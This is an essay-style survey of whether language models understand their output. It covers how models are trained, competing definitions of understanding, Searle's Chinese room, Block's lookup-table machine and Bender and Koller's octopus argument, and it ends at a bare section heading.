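# Whether language models understand the content they produce

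## What language models do and what "understanding" can mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. They hold conversations, write working code and summarise books, but researchers disagree about whether they understand any of it. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as what happens inside the network when it produces an answer, and partly about the word "understand". Philosophers and psychologists define the word in several ways, and a system that is not a person may meet some of these definitions but not others. The question also matters in practice, because people trust doctors and lawyers partly on the assumption that they understand the case.

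### How a language model produces text

Engineers call the pieces of text tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". For any text it receives, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell illustrates this in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) with the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good model should give "expected" and "deserved" high probabilities and "grapes" a very low one. To use invented numbers, "expected" might get 45 percent, "deserved" 30 percent, "had" 5 percent and "grapes" less than a millionth, with the remaining 20 percent or so spread over tens of thousands of other tokens.

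A separate part of the program then picks a token. It can always take the most likely one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case it picks "deserved" about three times in ten. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It produces essays and computer programs by repeating this loop.

Wolfram (2023) describes a language model's task as producing a "reasonable continuation" of the text so far, and asks the reader to imagine scanning billions of pages for every occurrence of a phrase and counting which words come next. Counting works for short phrases, but most longer passages have never appeared before, so the network has to estimate the next word from passages that resemble the new one in some respect. A large part of the debate about understanding is over what that resemblance consists of inside the network,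 which could be shared wording, shared grammar, or a shared situation in the world.

Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first stage, a program feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, often trillions of words, and has it predict each next token. The program compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Pretraining produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as good at plausible continuation but unreliable at following instructions or holding a conversation. If a user types a request for a recipe, a base model may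 well produce another request for a recipe, because on some web pages one such request follows another. Pretraining also makes the word the author wrote more probable whether or not the sentence was true.

Preference tuning turns the base model into one that people can talk to. Engineers usually begin by training it further on sample instructions with good responses. Then people compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and engineers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Further training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that preference tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The common picture of a polite filter over an unchanged core is therefore mistaken. After tuning, the model's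 probabilities lean towards what human raters liked and no longer estimate how a web page would continue.

Developers also train the most capable models on tasks with checkable answers. A program can compare the solution of a mathematics problem with the known result, or run code against tests. The model produces many attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed the check more probable. Models trained this way typically write out long working before they answer, which improves their results on logic and mathematics. This working is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because the check may cover only the final answer. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and some models even did better after training on nonsensical steps.

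### "S understands T"

Whether language models understand what they produce depends partly on what "understand" means. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about machine understanding should put it in the form "system S understands target T" and say what S, T and "understands" stand for. The four, who work in computer science, philosophy and psychology, decline to choose among the definitions.

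The target matters because "language" covers word meanings and English syntax, among other things, and a system could understand one and not another. The choice of system matters at least as much. S might be a class of networks, one trained network with fixed weights, that network together with a search engine and other tools, or a network and a person working as a unit, and the answer can differ for each. On FreshQA, a test of up-to-date factual knowledge, Lin reports that GPT-4's accuracy rose by 32.6 to 49.0 percent when the prompt included retrieved documents, although the weights were the same. Asking whether "GPT-4" understands a current event therefore combines two questions, one about the network alone and one about the network with retrieved documents.

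Results are even harder to interpret when a person works with the model. In a 2024 randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning that Lin describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points above physicians with conventional resources, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the conventional group. In a later trial using the same cases, the clinician and model assessed each case separately before the model wrote a synthesis. Clinicians' accuracy reached 82 to 85 percent, against 75 percent with conventional resources. A doctor and model together can therefore perform worse than the model alone, or better than doctors usually do, depending on how they divide the work. Neither result is enough to judge the trained network on its own.

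Chen and colleagues sort definitions of understanding into two core accounts. On a model-based account, understanding something means having the right internal representation of it. A person who understands a subway system has something like a map in the head, and a machine that understands it would need an internal structure that preserves how the stations connect. On an ability-based account, understanding something means performing well on a suitable range of tasks involving it, regardless of how the system does so. These tasks include answering questions about it, predicting its behavior, and saying what would happen if it were different.

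Each account has a standard difficulty. For the representation-based account, it is that a network might contain a representation without using it. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it, and most people would hesitate to say that this person understands gravity. The ability-based account needs a way to infer a general ability from a finite list of successes, and a high test score is weaker evidence of that ability once somebody has optimised the system for the test.

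Some philosophers would add a requirement to either account. One possible requirement is the right causal history. On this view, an image classifier that files a photograph under "class 949" is making a judgement about strawberries because its training images were photographs of strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. The other is conscious experience. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not experienced love, even if she knows how to use the word. A theorist who requires experience can accept that a machine has every relevant ability and representation and still deny that it understands.

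### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues test the accounts on two imaginary systems. Both take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a table of past observations. EQUATION uses the Newtonian formula d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. It returns 4.9 metres for one second and 19.6 metres for two. The formula ignores air resistance, so it can be wrong about real falls, while the observations in the table include the effect of air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 percent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 percent.

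Two scientists look at these results. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects because it scored higher. Dr Decode favors EQUATION because its internal workings capture how distance depends on time, and LOOK-UP's do not. They agree on the data but disagree about how the score relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks the score is at least part of what understanding consists of, while Dr Decode thinks it is indirect evidence of something else, and misleading in this case. More tests of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement.

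Testing the systems on new inputs might distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, up to a point. If someone enters 2.5 seconds and the table has no row for it, LOOK-UP returns nothing, while EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres. An ability-based theorist who cares about new cases can therefore agree with Dr Decode about which system understands more but reject Dr Decode's reason. This version of the ability-based account seems more plausible, and it is closer to what AI researchers do, since they routinely build tests from cases that the training data should not contain.

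The extra requirements give less clear results. If LOOK-UP's entries came from measurements, it has a direct causal link to real falling objects, though perhaps only enough to support a narrow target such as "these falls, under these conditions". EQUATION's origin is unspecified. Requiring conscious experience does not obviously separate the two systems. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block built well-known thought experiments around systems similar to LOOK-UP, which reply sensibly by mechanically following rules or retrieving answers.

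### Competence and performance

Real language models are harder to judge than LOOK-UP because nobody can read off their contents at a glance. Psychologists and linguists describe the resulting problem by distinguishing competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how well a system does on a given test. Mitchell illustrated the difference with two students in the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). One student has competence without performance because he could solve the problem but freezes under stress. The other has memorised a textbook problem with its solution and fails as soon as the teacher changes it slightly, which makes this a case of performance without competence.

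Language models can resemble either student. Memorisation is the better-known worry, since a model that has read much of the internet may have already seen the test questions. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming benchmark problems from before 2021, where its training data ended, and sharply worse on later ones. A person's score would not need this check, because no person has read and retained thousands of web pages of solved programming problems. Failures can mislead as well. Millière and Buckner note that a model may fail a test because of a demand unrelated to the ability being studied, such as an unfamiliar answer format.

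Careful test design can help show whether a model has learned English grammar or only matches neighbouring words. In one test, researchers give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". The noun nearest the verb is singular, so a system that relies on the nearest noun will give "is" the higher probability. Modern models favour "are", and Millière and Buckner count a large body of such results as evidence that the models track sentence structure. The test covers only a piece of syntax, so passing it does not settle whether the model understands what keys or cabinets are.

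### The redescription fallacy

Many people would like to settle the question from the training procedure instead of testing the models, but doing so can involve what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to infer from a true premise, that pretraining minimises error in predicting the next token, that predicting tokens is all the models do, and therefore that they cannot reason or do anything else sophisticated. David Leslie, a critic quoted by Keller and Eisenmann, argued this way in 2023. He held that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence" and concluded that they lack basic capacities for meaning.

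Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in this argument. It leaves out everything after pretraining, when engineers optimise the network for goals other than prediction. It also treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The second mistake matters more because it applies even to a pure base model. "Predicts the next token" describes the form of the output, not the computation that produces it, just as "outputs one legal move at a time" doesn't explain how a chess program chooses its moves. Keller and Eisenmann make the point with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

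The analogy with evolution shows only a possibility, since selection for reproduction also produced simple organisms such as bacteria. Millière and Buckner accept that the training setup constrains what a model can learn, and that mathematicians can prove limits on what a given network design can compute. They object to people who consider nothing else.

They apply the name "redescription fallacy" only to the dismissive inference, but an optimistic inference from the same premise has the same flaw. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview that a network which learns to predict text accurately must be learning a "world model", an internal picture of the people and things the text describes. Such a picture would help with prediction, as knowing who committed the crime would help to predict the last line of a detective story. But training favours whatever lowers the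 prediction error, and on text that resembles the training data, a vast stock of associations between phrases would lower it too. LOOK-UP is a small example of a system that predicts well with no model of what it predicts. Sutskever himself said in autumn 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had already learned a world model like a person's from prediction, though it is compatible with a patchy one.

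Lin sees the two inferences as mirror images and takes a position between them. Lin holds that current models have substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains, where they can use information appropriately across tasks, but lack the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. In Chen and colleagues' terms, Lin accepts much of the ability-based claim and denies the claim about experience. Whether or not this is the right balance, it rests on evidence about how trained models behave, which the argument has to rely on because the training goal settles so little.

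### The two camps in 2023, and Mitchell in 2026

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, March 2023), the classic account of the dispute, described a field divided roughly in half. It cited a 2022 survey that asked researchers in natural-language processing whether they agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed. The statement concerned what is possible in principle, so nearly half of the respondents rejected a much weaker claim than that GPT-3 understood English.

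One camp held that large models truly understood language and could reason in a general way, though not yet at a human level, and that making them larger would close the gap. They cited the quality of the models' text and their benchmark scores. The opposing camp held that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning, because they had no experience of the world and no mental models of it. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate this with the word "tickle". A model can use the word correctly but has never felt a tickle, and on this view understanding the word means connecting it to the sensation rather than to other words. Some scholars thought the debate was misplaced and compared language models to libraries or encyclopedias, which hold a great deal of knowledge without understanding any of it.

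The framework of 2026 makes it easier to see how much these people were addressing different questions. The optimists' evidence was about abilities, but the tickle argument is about experience, so no benchmark score could answer it. Mitchell and Krakauer leaned towards a model-based view, in which human understanding rests on concepts, compact mental models that include causes. They compared the growth of understanding to the move from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's gravity. They thought the language models of the time mostly lacked such concepts, but they also asked whether statistical correlations on a large enough scale might produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, or amount to a new, nonhuman form of it.

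Three years and several generations of models later, Mitchell remains sceptical that language models have humanlike understanding. She told Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" that training on human-made data could get this far, and in The Yale Review she grants that the models have grasped syntax and that text carries an enormous amount of information about the world. But she objects that their abilities are jagged, since they do brilliantly on one problem and fail on another that looks the same to a person. One of her examples is a sum about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them rather small. The answer is 190 regardless of the kiwis' size, but researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse. She concludes that whatever world models such systems contain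 "are not like ours".

The experiments Mitchell describes in detail used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often the systems of late 2026 make mistakes like the one about small kiwis. Her point about the word "understanding" may hold up longer. When Quanta's interviewer asked what would count as evidence that a machine understands, she replied that the term has too many meanings for a single answer, and mentioned a philosopher who had distinguished 25 types. She doubts that there is one thing called real understanding. A chatbot can write a coherent short story, she said, and then fail in odd ways when someone questions it about the story. She suggested that deep understanding might be understanding along many such dimensions at once.

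## The Chinese room and the lookup table: whether following rules can amount to understanding

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) makes a well-known argument against machine understanding. Searle agreed that understanding comes in kinds and degrees, but he thought the clear cases were enough, so his argument does not depend on choosing one sense of the word. He understood English well, French less well, German worse, and Chinese not at all. He argued that a computer understands every language exactly as well as he understood Chinese, however good its answers are and whatever program it runs.

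### The man in the room

Searle had in mind programs like those Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer no, although the story doesn't include that detail. It could do so because the programmers had given it a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some enthusiasts held that such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

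Searle then imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call one batch a story and another questions, or that they read his replies as answers. Searle supposes that the rules are so good, and that he becomes so quick at following them, that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers look equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English ones. Since a computer running the program does nothing that he isn't doing, Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

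In 1984 he restated the argument as three premises, which *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in roughly this form:

1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols by their shape and take no account of what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Form by itself is neither the same thing as content nor enough to produce it.

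It follows that running a program is not enough to give anything a mind. The room is Searle's evidence for the last premise, because the man in it has all the formal rules anyone could give him and still doesn't know what the characters mean. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, and he allowed that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain might understand too. But he argued that a program alone could not supply those powers, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anything wet.

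### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

Searle had tried the story out on researchers at several universities, and he spends much of the paper answering their objections. Many of them made the systems reply. They agreed that the man understands no Chinese but treated him as one component of a system, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rule book, the stored characters and the scratch paper, and perhaps the whole system understands. This reply challenges the evidence for the premise that form is not enough for content, because the man's ignorance proves little if he was never the right candidate for understanding.

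Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the characters and does all the work in his head, outside the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still does not know which character means hamburger. Searle added that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since someone could describe digestion as information processing.

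The memorising answer assumes that if anything inside the man understood Chinese, the man would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block both reject this and think the case would be more like two people sharing one head. Cole argues that if somebody asks in Chinese how tall the speaker is, or what he had for breakfast, the answers will not describe Searle, and Searle's memories and opinions will play no part in producing them. So if the program creates any understanding, it belongs to somebody other than Searle, and his failure to understand Chinese is no evidence against it. This argument weakens one reason for thinking that no such person exists, but it doesn't show that one does.

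In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program that a person could carry out with pencil and paper without knowing chess, or even knowing that a game was going on. Many people would say that the operator and the instructions together play chess, even if the operator doesn't know how. But nobody would say that a simulated storm is wet. Much of the argument about the systems reply is over whether following the right rules can produce real understanding, as it can produce real chess, or only a simulation of it, as with the storm. The Chinese room thought experiment doesn't settle that question.

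The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can see and handle the things its words refer to. The reply denies none of the three premises. It accepts that form is not enough and adds grounding, a connection between words and things. Searle counted this as a concession, and he thought the addition would achieve nothing. Some of the characters reaching the man might come from the camera, and some of those he passes out might move the robot's legs, but to him they would be more squiggles. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a connection running through a little man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind, and that Searle had not shown that every kind would fail.

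Researchers at Berkeley and MIT offered the brain-simulator reply, in which a program copies every firing at the synapses of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. Anyone who denies that this machine understands seems to need to explain why the speaker does. The reply attacks the premise that form is not enough for understanding, because the machine and the speaker share the same formal pattern of firings. Searle responded by imagining the man in the room following the rule book to open and close valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the simulation reproduces the pattern of firings but leaves out the physical powers that let a brain produce understanding.

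Searle never specified those powers, and his critics have complained about it ever since. The water-pipe example also rests on weaker evidence than the original story, in which Searle could report from the inside that he understood nothing. With the pipes, he relies on the reader's feeling that plumbing doesn't understand things, which may be right but concerns a machine nobody has seen. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn countered with a case in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with chips, a few at a time, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, the person would probably go on talking just as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it.

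Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but thought that brains work differently, by transforming long lists of numbers in a network rather than by applying rules to symbols. Language models are networks of this kind, but that alone does not exempt them from Searle's argument. A network running on an ordinary computer is still executing a program, and a person with enough paper could do the same arithmetic without knowing what any of it was about. The premise that programs are formal therefore applies to language models as well as to Schank's restaurant script.

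### The size of the rule book

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and performs roughly 350 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person doing one of these by hand every second, without sleeping, would need about 11,000 years to produce one token and more than a million years to produce a short paragraph.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that Searle's story persuades people partly by hiding how much structure such a program would need. He called the story an "intuition pump", a thought experiment built to draw out a particular gut reaction, and in Edge's *Intuition Pumps* he recalls that he first used the term as a criticism. In a 1991 book, he argued that a program able to hold a real conversation would need memory, knowledge of the world and some capacity to reason. Searle did not deny that a program could have all this. But a reader who pictures a man matching squiggles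 is unlikely to think about it, and one who does may be less sure that nothing in the room understands.

The objection that the rule book would have to be enormous seems fair as a criticism of the Chinese room story. It is less effective against the premise the story supports, that form can never produce content, because a very large amount of form is still form. Readers who already find this premise obvious won't change their minds, but other readers lose their main reason for believing it.

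In *Fast Thinking* (1987), Dennett also objected to the phrase "program by itself". A program lying on a shelf cannot even add two and two, so it is no surprise that it can't understand Chinese, but a running program is a physical process with effects. David Chalmers made a similar point with a parody: recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so nobody could make a cake by following a recipe. Neither objection disputes Searle's premises, only that his conclusion about running machines follows from them. Searle did mean running machines, however. He held that a formal program gives the machine running it only the power to produce the next stage of the program, and that whatever else the hardware can do has nothing to do with the program. Dennett, by contrast, thought that reorganising how an object moves from one state to the next is exactly what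 could give it a mind.

He also argued that speed matters. If two machines ran the same program but one was a million times slower, only the fast one could steer a body through the world. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that slowness doesn't rule out thinking or consciousness. If aliens who thought a thousand times faster than people arrived, nobody would conclude that people had never understood their own languages. Maudlin's view looks more plausible for understanding, as distinct from getting by in a dangerous environment.

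### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block made a narrower argument than Searle's, against the idea that intelligence is only the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. This idea refines the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By "intelligence" Block meant having thought or reason at all, so his question is close to the question of understanding.

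Block asks the reader to imagine a large, well-funded team that lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because only finitely many strings of letters can be typed in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write them all as one particular person would answer, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

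The machine would pass any test of that length, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so he looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know how he does it.

Block concluded that behaviour alone does not determine whether a system is intelligent. Two systems could give equally sensible answers in every possible conversation when only one of them is intelligent, because how they produce the answers also matters. He allowed that there could be more than one intelligent way to produce them. If Martians behaved like people but had a very different psychology, he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His example is a serious problem for the simplest ability-based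 account of understanding. A user can expose LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, by entering a time it has no row for, but no question could expose Block's table because it has no missing rows.

Critics objected that nobody could build the lookup table. Block himself calculated that an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences, each drawn from about 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, could go 10^1500 ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was refuting a claim about what intelligence is, so his counterexample only had to be possible. Some AI researchers would amend the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it answers sensibly without searching through so many possibilities. Block pointed out that this concedes his case, because the new definition depends on what happens inside the system.

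He seems right on both points. But the size of the table matters a great deal for judging real machines. If nobody could ever build such a table, a machine that replies sensibly through long, unpredictable conversations must be doing something other than looking up replies.

### Whether a language model is such a table

A language model is far too small to store every conversation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or roughly 10^470, possible sequences of 100 tokens (about 75 words). Most of these are gibberish, and Block's table only needs the sensible ones, so this figure overstates the problem. But even if only two tokens made sense at each step, there would be 2^100 sequences, about 10^30, or about seven billion billion for every weight in GPT-3. A network can cover that many cases only by computing its continuations from something much more compact than a list.

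Measurements of trained models also count against the idea that they are lookup tables. Millière and Buckner, who ask whether language models are "Blockheads", as philosophers now call Block's machine, cite three studies from 2025. Prashanth and colleagues found that models memorise some of their training sequences word for word, but Morris and colleagues found that a model's capacity to memorise is limited. Padmakumar and colleagues found that models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Novelty alone is easy to produce, since a program that picked words at random would also generate new sequences. It counts against the table only because so much of what the models write is both new and sensible.

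A sceptic can accept all this and still have a better objection, which is that the models may interpolate. That is, they may handle a new case by blending similar memorised examples, and do badly when nothing in the training data is close enough. Millière and Buckner take this view seriously because small changes in the wording of a task can make a model's performance collapse. Such a system would compute its answers, but perhaps not in a way that counts as understanding.

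Block's argument leaves such a system's status open. He wrote that if engineers built a machine with general principles for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is despite owing a great deal to its parents. But he also described a machine that imitates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body, and he thought it was arguably not intelligent either, even though it computes its answers. He said his table lacked a certain "richness" of processing, but admitted that he couldn't say much about what that was. Applying his argument to a language model therefore requires finding out what the network computes.

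Searle's argument makes that investigation irrelevant. He wrote that nothing in it depended on the details of Schank's programs, so it also applies to language models, even though they learn their weights from text and Schank's team wrote their scripts by hand. If he is right, researchers could find a perfect map of a city inside a network and learn nothing about whether it understands streets, because the map would just be more formal symbols. Because the argument applies to every program, no test result could count in his favour.

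Philosophers who have returned to the argument since ChatGPT appeared tend to question whether it is useful to deny understanding so completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT said that it understood English and then, when asked about Searle, agreed that it lacked genuine comprehension. These answers contradict each other, and neither is good evidence, since the training data contain many examples of people making each claim. The entry also raises a harder problem for Searle. If some future system used language as well as people do in every situation, the "real" understanding it supposedly lacked would be impossible to detect and would make no difference to anything people use language for.

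In 2024, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein asked whether language models meet the conditions that existing theories set for a mental representation, such as carrying information about something or sharing its structure. They argued that the models meet several of these conditions, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Searle rejected theories that explain content through a system's causal connections, so he would not have accepted a verdict based on them. People who accept such a theory can use experiments to help determine whether a particular network has contents.

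## The octopus thought experiment: whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Searle took a finished program for granted and asked whether running it could amount to understanding. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked what a program could learn from text in the first place. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text "has a priori no way to learn meaning", no matter how much text it gets. ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding.)

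### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs behind, so the two type messages to each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O can't see the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will answer A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

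O manages small talk well, because chat about the day is mostly social and only needs to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends B detailed instructions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to and couldn't build one. But those words appear in similar contexts to "nail" and "mango", and B used to answer messages about such things with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well accept it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller think A would discover the deception at this point. GPT-2, an OpenAI model of the time, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they typed in a similar plea.

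Bender and Koller argue that O succeeded for as long as it did because A supplied the meaning of its messages herself. People who send English sentences usually mean something by them, so she assumed that O did too. The thought experiment resembles Searle's Chinese room, but the man in the room passes every test, while Bender and Koller predict that a hard enough test would expose the octopus.

### The argument step by step

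Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, meaning what a speaker uses e to convey or accomplish. Understanding e means working out i. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, involves an actual window. They argue that a word's standing meaning, which stays constant across uses, must also connect to the world, because a sentence can't be true or false without that connection.

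The argument then has three steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A system that trains on text alone receives only the expressions.
3. Nothing can learn a relation between two sets of things from one of the sets.

Such a system therefore cannot learn meaning. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described much the same difficulty, which he called the symbol grounding problem. His example was a person who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, so the person cannot learn what any of them mean unless some connect to something other than characters.

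Bender and Koller give two more examples besides the octopus. In one, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but on no data from running it, and is then asked for the output of a program. In the other, a model is trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are "patently unfair", and this is their point. The tests would be fair if the training data included what the programs output or what the sentences were about.

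*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that Bender and Koller's definition of meaning rules out understanding in any system that deals only with form. This is true of a system that has only form, but step 3 goes beyond the definition. People produce text in response to the world, so text might carry enough traces of the world for a good learner to work backwards, as astronomers do when they work out what distant stars are made of from starlight alone. A definition can't settle whether text carries enough. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), an early reply, held that a language model could in principle come to master language much as a person does.

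The argument is also about what is possible in principle. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) objects to researchers who cite it as though Bender and Koller had measured how well particular models perform. Bender and Koller did predict, though, that the octopus's use of language would eventually diverge from that of someone who knows what the words are about. A chatbot of 2026 would advise A much better than GPT-2 did, which makes the bear a poor example. But this doesn't refute the prediction, because the argument covers systems trained purely to predict text, and developers now also train their models on images and on people's judgements of the answers.

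In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell) and a fourth author called a language model a "stochastic parrot", with "stochastic" meaning governed by chance. They described it as a system that stitches together pieces of text according to how likely they are to combine, with no reference to meaning. The phrase soon became a general insult for AI, and in 2026 Bender and Mitchell clarified that it describes language models and not all AI. Bender called it a description rather than a hypothesis, and granted that models trained on images together with text have a "thin" understanding. That concession fits the original argument, since a captioned photograph pairs language with something outside it. Calling the phrase a description is harder to reconcile with the octopus story, where the claim about meaning came with a testable prediction.

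### Ants, Luke and Peano

Some philosophers reply that step 2 is wrong about text, because the words in a training set have histories that connect them to things. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

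Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that one false sentence. Everything of substance that he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from people who picked it up from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view, known as externalism, in the 1970s. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both would have had the same beliefs about "water", yet the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

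If reference is this easy, a language model's lack of experience with Peano, or with apples, doesn't stop its words from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen think the real question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They leave this open, but they offer a case that, unlike the octopus, suggests text alone could be enough. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with anyone is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined the community and can refer to Peano. But readers may be influenced more by the fact that Izzy is a human being who wants to get out than by the text he exchanges.

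This reply runs into trouble over wants and intentions. Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues against Mandelkern and Linzen on this ground. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention can't be demanding, because children refer to things without ever thinking about reference. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, also relies on Kripke. As Millière and Buckner describe his solution, engineers build models to reproduce patterns from human text, and this design preserves the reference of a name just as the speaker's intention would. Millière and Buckner also report that the philosopher Jessica Pepp drops the requirement altogether, arguing that people sometimes refer involuntarily and that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass a name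 on.

Even if one of these proposals shows that a model's words refer, it doesn't show what the model can learn. Mandelkern and Linzen say they are asking about the first, while Bender and Koller were asking about the second. The two questions can have different answers, since Luke's word refers to Peano although Luke has learned next to nothing about him. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives the more extreme example of a model that has learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops. This model would have the same causal connection to its training text as a good one, so if that connection were enough for understanding, it would understand English.

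### Photocopies and Marion Starlight

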